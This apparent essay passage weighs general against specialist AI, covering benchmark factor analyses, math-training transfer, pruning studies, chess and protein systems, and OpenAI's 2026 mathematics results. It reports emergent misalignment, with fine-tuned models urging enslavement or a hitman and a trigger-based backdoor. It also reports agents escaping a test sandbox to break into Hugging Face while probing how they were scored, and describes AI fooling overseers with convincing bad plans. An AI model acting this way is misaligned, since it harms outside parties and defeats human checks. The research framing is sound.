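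Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of model size from the correlations between scores on 19 reasoning tasks. Using a large number of publicly available models, he estimated how well a model of each size should do on each task, then correlated the differences between actual and expected scores. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explained some of the pattern, but models that did better than expected for their size on one task still tended to do so on others. Better training data may be the reason, since Kearns removed only the effect of parameter count.

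Kearns also found that the number of factors depends on the scale used for the scores. When he used raw percentages, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tasks shared. He then stretched the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where scores bunch up, and added model size to the analysis. This produced two large factors instead, accounting for 41 and 36 per cent. He credits the new statistical model with removing a factor that was mostly a proxy for size. But when he stretched the scale without adding size, he got almost the same factors, so most of the change came from the scale.

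The general factor may also be weakening. On four tests, Krakauer found that it explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models that reason at length. He interprets this as growing specialisation. But the second figure comes from only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so even random scores would often give a first factor nearly that large.

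### What training in mathematics does to other abilities

Correlational studies compare finished models, which differ in many ways at once. In a transfer experiment, researchers train a model in one subject and see what else improves, so they know what caused the change.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, only on mathematics problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trained it to imitate worked solutions. A larger model had written these solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

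They tested the copies on mathematics, on other reasoning (science, medicine, coding and planning), and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation or following instructions. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitated solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
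| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics. But the copy trained by imitation lost more than half of its score on tasks that need little reasoning, while the copy trained with rewards improved on all three groups of tasks. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast among more than 20 reasoning models from other developers, although those models also differed in size and training data.

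Goldfeder and colleagues had warned that training on one task can damage performance on another, and this happened to the imitator. The other copy learned from the same problems without the damage, so the cause was the way the imitator learned rather than a conflict between mathematics and conversation.

The gains in other reasoning are less impressive than the averages suggest. On the planning test, the model scored 10.7 per cent before training and 65.4 per cent after reinforcement learning, which accounts for about two thirds of that copy's average gain. Without this test, the copy gained an average of 9.5 points and the imitator only 0.9. Mathematics problems seem unlikely to teach that much about planning. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to answer in the form the test requires, since a model that has only been pretrained may know the answer but fail to give it in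 that form.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) measured transfer from one kind of mathematics to another. A model learned to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Its score on a separate set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 13 to 55 per cent after imitation, then to 65 per cent after reinforcement learning. The original score was low largely because the model didn't follow the answer template, which it learned during the imitation stage. The paper therefore credits the transfer to reinforcement learning, which added ten percentage points.

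*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about what reinforcement learning teaches. The study varied the training prompts and the reward method independently. In one version, the model trained on ordinary chat requests, and a second network scored the quality of its answers. It improved at mathematics and coding nearly as much as a model trained on mathematics problems with a program checking the answers.

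Ordinary chat contains little mathematics, so the model probably didn't learn much mathematics from it. More likely, the training helped the model make better use of what it had already learned in pretraining. If the same is true of Huan and colleagues' model, its improvement in science and coding doesn't show that it learned anything about those subjects from mathematics.

Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Models improved at open-ended requests only if they learned from the scoring network, and they improved more when the practice requests were more open-ended. The study tested only single answers from small models (3 to 8 billion parameters), so it doesn't show whether long agentic tasks would follow the same pattern.

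*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also found that skills transfer better in some directions than in others. It compared training in mathematics, coding, general reasoning and SQL, a database query language. Training in mathematics helped with all the others, most of all general reasoning, where it added 25.9 points. Training in the others either did not improve mathematics or made it worse. SQL was the most isolated of the four. These results are based on the minimum accuracies that the study's method can guarantee, not on test scores, so they may understate how much a model improved.

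Practice in mathematics helps with many other tasks, which fits Yudkowsky's argument about shared subproblems. SQL looks like a tool with one use, and its weak transfer fits Hanson's position. But all these experiments start from pretrained models, which may already have learned most of what the tasks have in common, as in the bridge example.

### When training on bad code changes everything else

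Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report a surprising transfer experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In every example, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

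It also began giving malicious answers that had nothing to do with code. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, and when a user complained about her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate rose to about 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

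They ran several controls to find out which part of the training was responsible:

- Training on secure code did not have this effect.
- Training a model to comply with harmful requests made it more obedient to such requests, but did not make it malicious in general.
- Training on the same insecure code did not have this effect if the user had explicitly asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class.

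The last control is the most revealing, because the model learned to write the same code without becoming malicious. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intention is what matters. An assistant that slips flaws into a stranger's program seems like the kind of character who would also give other bad advice.

Training data other than code can also produce the effect. Betley and colleagues produced it with lists of numbers that had unpleasant associations, such as 666. Other researchers produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips about extreme sports, with misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent. It also appeared in a model that had only been pretrained, so it doesn't depend on the later training that developers use to make assistants behave well. But most of GPT-4o's answers remained harmless, and misaligned answers were more common when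 a question resembled the training examples in format.

This is evidence about what a model tends to do, not about its skills. GPT-4o could already describe how to hire a hitman, and training on code only made it more likely to suggest doing so. If someone trained AlphaZero to play bad chess moves, it would not start recommending crimes, because it has no information about them. The experiment therefore shows that in a model that can already code and manipulate people, a small amount of training aimed at one ability can change how it uses the other. It doesn't show that learning to code brings a system closer to being able to manipulate people.

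Yudkowsky's argument about which solutions a search finds first may help explain why the effect spreads. A single change that makes the model malicious would reduce its error on all 6,000 examples. To become malicious only when writing code, the model would also have to learn an exception for everything else, which the examples didn't teach. When Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only if a particular trigger appeared in the request, those models gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. A narrow disposition is therefore possible, but here it required training data that showed the model when the behavior applied.

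Stopping the training early did not solve the problem either. Another model began to differ from one trained on secure code first in how insecure its code was, and then, after about 40 steps, in how misaligned its answers were. It kept improving at the coding task after that point, so a developer who stopped before the misalignment appeared would have a model that had only partly learned its task.

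### Looking for shared parts inside a network

Test scores can't show whether a model solves two tasks in the same way, so some researchers look inside the network. In 2023 Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick compared how a version of GPT-2 handled two simple tasks. The first was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something from the other. The second was to read a list of coloured objects and name the colour of one. Both tasks require picking one word from earlier in the text and ignoring similar ones.

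About 78 per cent of the attention heads that mattered were the same in both tasks. (Attention heads are the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another.) The model was much worse at the colour task, partly because some of the heads that should have suppressed wrong answers didn't. When the researchers made four heads behave as they did in the other task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, which suggests that the model already had the parts it needed but wasn't using all of them.

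In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found almost the opposite within a single subject, arithmetic. The several language models they studied relied on a collection of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and they found no general procedure of the kind that children learn. No single pattern gives the right answer, but together they usually favour it. This resembles Yudkowsky's description of GPT-3 as a mass of memorised shallow patterns, and is roughly what Hanson would expect from a mind made up of many small tools.

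Both findings can be true, because parts can be common to many tasks at one level and specific to one task at another. Nearly every task involves copying something from earlier in the text. Similarly, a payroll program and a chess database might use the same sorting routine, but neither would be close to doing the other's job. In these two studies, researchers tested only much simpler work than engineering or psychology. To find out whether those two fields are close, they would have to look for common parts that do something harder, such as forming hypotheses or making plans.

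Huan and colleagues also measured how far training moved their models' typical internal activity from where it started. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning moved it by 8.5 units and imitation by 19.2. They conclude that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it preserves more of the original model. But on tasks that need little reasoning, the two methods moved it by almost the same amount, 36.9 and 38.2, even though one copy scored 53.2 per cent on those tasks and the other 21.1. The size of the movement therefore can't fully explain the difference in forgetting.

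### Hard tests passed and easy ones failed

If one general ability explained everything a model could do, a model that passed very hard tests should also pass easy ones. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. In one of them, tokens are hidden in a row of boxes and the player opens the boxes one at a time. Once a box has produced its token, there is no reason to open it again. The score is:

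score = share of tokens found × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

For example, a player who finds 6 of 8 tokens and makes 10 avoidable errors in 40 guesses scores 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56.

Eleven people averaged 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, which the models could always see. The best models did about as well when the boxes were described in words, but many did badly when they saw a picture. GPT-5 scored 0.631 from pictures alone and 0.989 when it also received a description. In three identical runs on the easier picture version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41, and its scores varied widely.

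In another test, the player completes a grid of patterns. People got about 81 per cent right when the patterns were shapes, but only about 44 per cent when they were strings of symbols. The models did better with symbols. The underlying puzzle is similar in both versions, but which version is harder depends on who is solving it.

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models struggle to work with information they already have. But the description didn't give GPT-5 any new information about the boxes, so its improvement could also mean that it had trouble reading the pictures. In that case, GPT-5 could solve the puzzle but lacked a separate ability that people use without noticing. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may read pictures better.

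Haznitrama and colleagues found both a strong general factor and very uneven abilities. The two findings are compatible because factor analysis subtracts each test's average before comparing models. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on a test in words and 10, 20 and 30 on the same test in pictures. The correlation between the two tests is 1, and a single factor explains all the variance, even though every model scores 60 points lower with pictures. The factor shows which models are better than others, so it can't reveal a weakness that all of them have.

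The general factor also depends on which tests go into it. Models' scores on the grid of shapes were almost unrelated to their average on standard benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.09. With many tests of that kind, researchers would probably have found a weaker one.

Models from different companies seem to be uneven in similar ways, perhaps because the companies use similar methods and data. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) estimated how good six AI systems were at 18 basic abilities, which covered memory, control of attention, understanding of objects and space, and social understanding. The estimates varied more between abilities than between model families.

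Chollet's account predicts this kind of profile better than most, because in his view a high score on one test shows little about how a system would do elsewhere. The results also fit Yudkowsky and Soares's guess that GPT-5 was less general at reasoning than a child. They fit less well with the idea that today's models already get most of their abilities from a single general skill, which Yudkowsky and Soares never claimed.

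Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 employees in six fields which of the 18 abilities mattered most in their work. The answers for different activities converged on a common core of abilities, which supports the claim that outwardly different jobs make similar demands on workers. But the employees rated how important each ability was, not how much their learning in one job would help them in another, so the survey doesn't show that a machine would learn those jobs together.

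## Is a general system the easiest way to get a strong specialist?

A developer who wants an AI mathematician can train it on mathematics alone, or train a broad system first and then concentrate on mathematics. The second route produces a general system even if the developer wanted only a mathematician. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) used small networks to study when narrow training works at all, and whether a narrow system can be extracted from a broad one.

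### Learning the parts first

Their main experiment uses parity, which is 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. In each of four simple tasks, the network has to find the parity of a different set of four bits. In the composite task, it has to find the parity of all 16 of those bits. Every input also contains 48 bits that don't matter for any task, and nobody tells the network which bits are which. Four more bits show which task to do.

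For example, the four groups might be 1011, 0110, 1000 and 1111. They contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 ones, so the answers to the simple tasks are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Together they contain 10 ones, so the answer to the composite is 0. A network that can already compute the four simple answers has a shortcut, because the parity of 1, 0, 1 and 0 is also 0.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five tasks in equal shares. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. Since only a fifth of the mixture was composite, the successful networks typically saw about 40 million composite examples, a fiftieth of the number seen by the networks trained on that task alone.

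Parity is hard to learn because a network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than chance. The missing bit reverses the answer half the time, so gradient descent gets almost no signal until the network has found all 16. There are about 4.9 × 10^14 ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose 4, and the simple tasks let the network find the right bits four at a time.

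Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer learns the four simple parities and the second layer combines them. Networks with two hidden layers learned the composite much faster than networks with one, and somewhat more often (27 of 40 against 19). But even the networks with one hidden layer did better with the simple tasks than without them, so this division between layers isn't the whole explanation.

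The breadth that helped here came only from the composite's own parts. A designer who knew those parts could train on them and leave out everything else. The experiment therefore supports training on a skill's prerequisites, which requires much less than training on all human knowledge. But a developer who trains on everything doesn't need a list of prerequisites, and nobody has one for a field like engineering.

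Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show such strong effects. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a huge collection of text.

### Cutting a narrow model out of a broad one

Even if the training has to be broad, a developer could try to remove the unwanted abilities afterwards. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two separate families of parity tasks, then pruned them by deleting the neurons that mattered least to the first family. If each family had its own neurons, this would have kept the first skill and destroyed the second.

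The two skills were entangled. Accuracy on the first family fell quickly, although a little retraining could restore it. Even after the heaviest pruning that preserved the wanted skill, a little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted one too. The degree of entanglement varied a lot between networks. Michaud and colleagues separated the skills more cleanly by first training on the wanted task with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero. After that, they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

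They also tried to make a small language model that was good only at predicting Python code. They compared three methods:

- training a new model from scratch on Python
- distillation, which trains a new model to copy the predictions of a larger one, in this case the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama
- pruning a 1-billion-parameter Llama and retraining what was left on Python.

Pruning did substantially better than either alternative for a given model size and amount of Python. The comparison doesn't count the resources used to train Llama, so it shows what is efficient for someone who already has a general model, as nearly everyone in the field now does.

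Oddly, it hardly mattered which parts they deleted. Removing parts at random did more damage at first than removing those that seemed least relevant to Python, but retraining closed the gap. In one run, by the time the carefully pruned model got back to the original model's error of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one was at 1.301. So Llama's knowledge of Python doesn't seem to be in one place, or at least not in a place that this method can find.

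Michaud and colleagues admit that their way of choosing what to prune was simple, and that better methods might separate skills more cleanly. They also tested the pruned language models only on Python, which is the most important limit for safety. They didn't check whether a model that had lost most of its neurons and still predicted code well had also kept some of its knowledge of chemistry or people.

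They end with two possibilities. If a general model is a large collection of separate circuits for particular tasks, developers should be able to copy out the ones they need. If it depends on a single algorithm, a narrow system as strong as a general one may be very hard to make. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about a similar question, and the pruning experiments don't settle it, because entangled skills could come from one algorithm or from many small circuits that happen to share neurons.

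### Games and proteins

The most competent systems in some domains are still narrow, and chess is the clearest example. Michaud and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they begin their paper by saying that the most competent systems in any domain are now general.

Chess ratings predict results with this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

In August 2025 several general language models played a chess tournament on Kaggle, and OpenAI's o3 won. Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the final, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1,200. Stockfish, a specialist chess program, is rated more than 3,600 on the usual lists for computers. Under the standard Elo formula, a gap of 2,400 points means that o3 could expect about one point from a million games against Stockfish. This estimate is very rough, because ratings for people and programs come from separate pools. Newer language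 models may play better, but they would need an enormous improvement to catch up with Stockfish.

DeepMind's AlphaZero became a strong chess specialist by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. It then beat the Stockfish of the time by 155 wins to 6, with 839 draws. Self-play on this scale was possible because the rules of chess fit in a short program, which can generate new positions and determine the winner with very little computation. Because AlphaZero was its own opponent, the opponent improved at the same rate as the learner, so AlphaZero always practised at the right level and won about as often as it lost.

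Predicting the shape of a protein is different because nobody has a fast and exact simulator of how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over half a century. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. It needed a large public archive in a standard format and a clear measure of how close each prediction was, but no general knowledge.

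Some breadth is useful even in this field. Meta's ESMFold started from a model that had learned to fill in missing parts of tens of millions of protein sequences, most of which had no known structure. It predicted structures much faster than AlphaFold 2, though less accurately overall. The useful breadth was a wide range of proteins, much as it was a wider range of parities in the parity experiment.

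A general system can use these specialists, so it doesn't have to beat them. An AI that can run programs can play superhuman chess by running Stockfish, which is free, even if it is bad at chess itself.

### A specialist overtaken by the next generalist

Programming contests allow an unusually direct comparison of general and specialised systems, because in February 2025 OpenAI published results for a general model, a specialised version of it and the next general model.

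The first general model was o1. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, OpenAI gave a copy of o1 further training in programming. Its engineers also designed a procedure for the contest, in which the model wrote thousands of programs for each problem, software grouped them by how they behaved on test inputs, and the system submitted the 50 most promising. This version, o1-ioi, finished near the middle of the field with 213 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal.

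Its successor, o3, scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions and without the hand-designed procedure. It had learned to do some of the procedure's work itself. On hard problems, it wrote a slow but simple program as well as a fast one, and checked that both gave the same answers.

| System | Rating on Codeforces, a contest website |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1 with further training in programming | 1,807 |
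| o1-ioi (the same, plus the contest procedure) | 2,214 |
| o3 | 2,724 |

Specialising o1 into o1-ioi raised its rating by 541 points. But o3, a general model, was rated 1,051 points above o1, and by the Elo formula used in chess it would beat o1-ioi about 95 per cent of the time. A team that spent the year perfecting o1-ioi would have had the best system only until the next general model arrived.

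o3 was newer than the specialist and had more training, so the comparison doesn't show that a general system beats a specialist on equal terms. OpenAI could presumably have specialised o3 as well. Programming problems are standard practice material for reasoning models, so o3 didn't learn to program from reading about other things. "General" here means that nobody had prepared it for this contest. In September 2025 OpenAI's general reasoning models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11.

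### Mathematics before 2026

Mathematics is a good test case because Ngo asked Yudkowsky in 2021 whether AI could make dramatic progress in it without a catastrophe. They discussed a non-agent theorem prover that would work inside a formal language such as Lean, where a computer can check every step of a proof.

For a few years developers followed roughly that route. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, announced in January 2024, contained a small language model trained from scratch on 100 million artificial geometry examples. A separate program produced the examples by working out the consequences of random diagrams. Like AlphaZero, AlphaGeometry could generate as much exact practice as its training required.

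The rest of mathematics has no such generator. DeepMind's AlphaProof trained much as AlphaZero did, but with Lean in place of the rules of a game, and it needed theorems to practise on. DeepMind used Gemini, its general language model, to translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean. AlphaProof's own network had also first learned from text and code, so even this specialist depended on broader systems at two points. In 2024, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal, though some problems took up to three days.

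A year later, a general reasoning model from OpenAI solved five of the six problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that the model worked in ordinary language, without tools, and in the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the students. Former medallists graded its answers. Jerry Tworek, a researcher at OpenAI, said the team had done "very little IMO-specific work". But Aristotle, a formal prover from Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six.

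A contributor to the Lean community's chat forum wrote that earlier groups collected problems in Lean and trained systems on them much as AlphaZero was trained on Go, while newer groups take a general language model and teach it to write Lean. The model can then check its own steps but otherwise isn't restricted in how it works.

### The results of 2026

Unlike Olympiad problems, research problems don't have known answers, and OpenAI's first attempts at them were hard to judge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an internal model attempted all ten problems in a research-level challenge whose answers only specialists could properly check.

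Progress was then very fast. By early August OpenAI had published ten results on long-standing open problems, from sphere packing to quantum complexity. They came from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released the next month. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000, based on OpenAI's prices for an earlier model. The model found the arguments, people wrote the papers with its help, and it then translated each proof into Lean.

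On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The question was whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down when the fluid starts out moving smoothly. OpenAI's answer is that they can, if a smooth force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the work went like this:

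1. Groups of agents running a new, unreleased model worked on several problems at once. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
2. Nearly 100 of them solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours.
3. OpenAI's staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used an AI system to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
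4. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof, 88 hours after the first agents had started. Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it.

Specialised methods had dominated this area for years. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers had used computers to simulate a fluid that seemed about to break down, then proved that the simulation's errors were too small to matter. OpenAI's agents instead produced an ordinary analytical proof.

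On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that the unreleased model had attempted in an evaluation. Most followed one fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates this at 1 to 20 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 130 billion tokens, which by that estimate is at least 6,500 times as many as a typical manuscript.

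OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and special cases of another 27 per cent. That would be about 6 per cent of the problems the model attempted. The true share could be a little higher, because International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant.

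### How much of it is right

When a proof compiles in Lean, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. But as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained about the ten results from August, a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the intended problem and judge whether the result matters. None of the ten had been peer reviewed at that point.

The paper that people read also has to match the proof in Lean, and a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper doesn't. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes,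 called the problem "apparently" solved and said the solution needs checking.

Only about 156 of the 372 main results in the October release (42 per cent) have a Lean proof, though Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), and by 10 October Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more that had needed repairs. If all 17 were main results without a Lean proof, that is 8 per cent of such results after only four days of checking.

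Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports reactions to the manuscripts OpenAI published. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of them to be correct or fixable but some to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop.

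On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more results. It said its system had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers, and had checked the proof in Lean, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*. It also released a proof that settles the Kakeya conjecture, a geometry question, in every dimension. The third claim concerns another Millennium problem, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics. That proof is 1,147 pages long, and Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is keeping it private until they are convinced it is correct.

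A Lean proof also doesn't show that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had actually found existing solutions that the keeper of the list of Erdős problems didn't know about (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). The 2026 results are much better supported. Some of the 372 will probably fail, but the 156 Lean proofs would be dramatic progress even if most of the other results failed.

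### A general route, as far as anyone can tell

Astra is not a mathematics specialist. In the release announcement, OpenAI showed it using a computer for game development, electrical engineering and everyday office work.

It is less certain that the stronger model behind Navier–Stokes and the manuscripts is general. OpenAI says it did unusually well on the company's benchmarks "including mathematics", calls it a frontier model and intends to release it, which suggests a general model. But in its announcement OpenAI didn't say how much of the training was in mathematics. OpenAI is also the source of the claim, reported in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland says people should treat that claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves.

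Other companies' results make a secret specialist less likely. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, the mathematicians who were working on closely related fluid problems, had spent almost a year using Claude and OpenAI's coding assistant. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports Meta's claim that mathematicians solved five open problems with its Muse Spark model in an ordinary chat window. All three are products for the general public.

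Breadth may have helped directly. Scientific American found that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, and attributed this and several similar breakthroughs to superhuman patience in putting such pieces together. A prover trained only on Lean would not have read either paper. But this is breadth within mathematics, and it doesn't show that the model also needed to know about cooking or office politics. To find out, someone would have to train a model of Astra's size on only mathematics and its prerequisites, and no company has reported doing that. Developers got the 2026 results with a general system first, but a narrower one might also have worked.

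The general system also came first for a commercial reason. Companies had already paid for general models to sell assistants and coding agents, so an AI mathematician cost them only the extra training. With a separate specialist, they would have had to justify the whole cost by sales in one small market.

The answer to Ngo's question so far seems to be yes, since AI has made dramatic progress in mathematics without anything like the catastrophe he and Yudkowsky were discussing. But the progress didn't come from a narrow prover, so it is much less reassuring than progress from one would have been. In 2025 Tworek said that OpenAI's general agent, its near-win in a programming contest and its Olympiad result had all come from the same reinforcement learning system. In July 2026, two months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI agents in a test escaped their restricted environment and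 broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face, as ETV Bharat also notes. Breaking into one company is far from taking over the world, but Ngo had hoped for a period in which AI was superhuman at research and poor at such things, and in these systems the two abilities appeared close together.

### What favours a specialist

The fields compare roughly like this:

| Field | Source of practice | Cost of scoring an attempt | Strongest systems |
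|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | unlimited, from the rules | almost nothing | specialists |
| Protein structure | a large archive of measurements | very low | specialists |
| Programming contests | many past problems | low, if there are good tests | general reasoning models |
| Research mathematics | mostly books and papers | low in Lean, high otherwise | general models that can use Lean |

Specialists beat general systems where the rules are fixed and a machine can practice a huge amount and have its attempts scored easily. An exact simulator provides all of this, but AlphaFold shows that a good archive of data can take its place.

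Mathematics offers a narrow system less practice at the right level than chess does. People expected the two to be similar, since mathematics also has fixed rules and Lean can check a finished proof exactly. But in self-play one side normally wins, so even a terrible player gets some successes to learn from. A prover that attempts a hard theorem may never succeed, and Lean rejects a proof that is nearly right. The networks trained only on the composite parity task had the same problem. A general model can get past it because people have written down the easier steps in textbooks and papers, which no formal prover could read.

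In programming contests, the advantage of generality is harder to explain, because a specialist has plenty of past problems and tests to train on. The time that reasoning models spend on each problem may matter more. Sheryl Hsu, who worked on OpenAI's Olympiad model, told Scientific American that increasing this time from minutes to hours gave surprising gains. The method works for any subject a model can reason about in words, so each improvement to it applies to all those subjects, and a team working on a single contest has to compete with all of these improvements.

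General systems can also produce the training data that specialists need. Until recently, translating human proofs into Lean was slow work for experts, and Meta's automatic translation of 26 textbooks in May 2026 was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine. In September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. A startup called Axiom Math then translated the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to tens of thousands of pages. With these translations, a developer could train a narrow prover on far more material than AlphaProof had, although general models would have done much of the translating.

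Most experimental science has nothing similar. A laboratory that could run 1,000 experiments at a time, each taking a week, would need about 850 years to run as many experiments as AlphaZero played games in nine hours. A specialist system in drug development or materials research therefore has to learn from an archive, if anyone has compiled one, or from the parts of the work that a computer can simulate. Where neither is available, a general model trained on the field's papers starts with a large advantage.

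## Can a strong engineer be kept ignorant of people and dangerous subjects?

A developer who builds an AI engineer from a general model starts with a system trained on many subjects an engineer doesn't need, such as how con artists work or how diseases spread. The developer could try to keep such subjects out of the training, or remove knowledge of them afterwards. The system would still have general intelligence, but its knowledge would have gaps.

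### The telephone call AlphaGo could not make

AlphaGo could not plan a late-night call to Lee Sedol because it modelled only the board. Yudkowsky points out that a general system with the job of winning the actual match could find that plan by learning some ordinary facts:

1. A person is choosing the moves on the other side.
2. People play worse when they haven't slept.
3. A ringing telephone wakes people up.
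4. Some internet services can place telephone calls.

The plan needs all of these facts, and a system that knows about telephones but not about sleep won't think of it. But the result of a real match also depends on many other things that a system could interfere with, including the car that takes Lee to the venue, the prize money and the computers that run the program.

Random gaps in knowledge are poor protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every route to a forbidden result needs five facts, and the system lacks a random tenth of the relevant facts. It has a 59 per cent chance of knowing all five facts for a given route (0.9^5). With ten independent routes, the chance that it lacks a needed fact for every one is only about 1 in 7,500. A well-chosen gap can protect much better, because different routes need some of the same facts. Most ways of making Lee lose depend on Lee being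 a person, so a system that knew nothing about people would miss nearly all of them.

Giving a general system a narrow job doesn't make it ignorant of people or dangerous subjects. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on a bounded test, and METR concluded in a report the following month that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

In 2021, Yudkowsky guessed that if anyone ever used a very powerful AI safely, the method would be 98 per cent keeping it from thinking about dangerous topics it didn't need and 2 per cent getting it to think safely about the dangerous topic it did need. He would rather have an AI design nanosystems than do alignment research, partly because alignment research seemed to require modelling human psychology in great detail.

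### An engineer with no model of people

In their 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argued that researchers should put more work into AI that does without human models. They use the term for what a system learns in order to predict people's preferences or to imitate their thinking or behaviour, such as a model that accurately predicts whether people would approve of a given outcome.

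One proposed reason to keep an engineering AI ignorant of people is that its users could trust their own checks more. For example, an AI might be built to design a transit system for a new city. Its developers test it on invented city data, and its plans look sensible and come with supporting arguments. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what people find convincing, it may have produced a bad plan that looks good, which can be easier than producing a good one.

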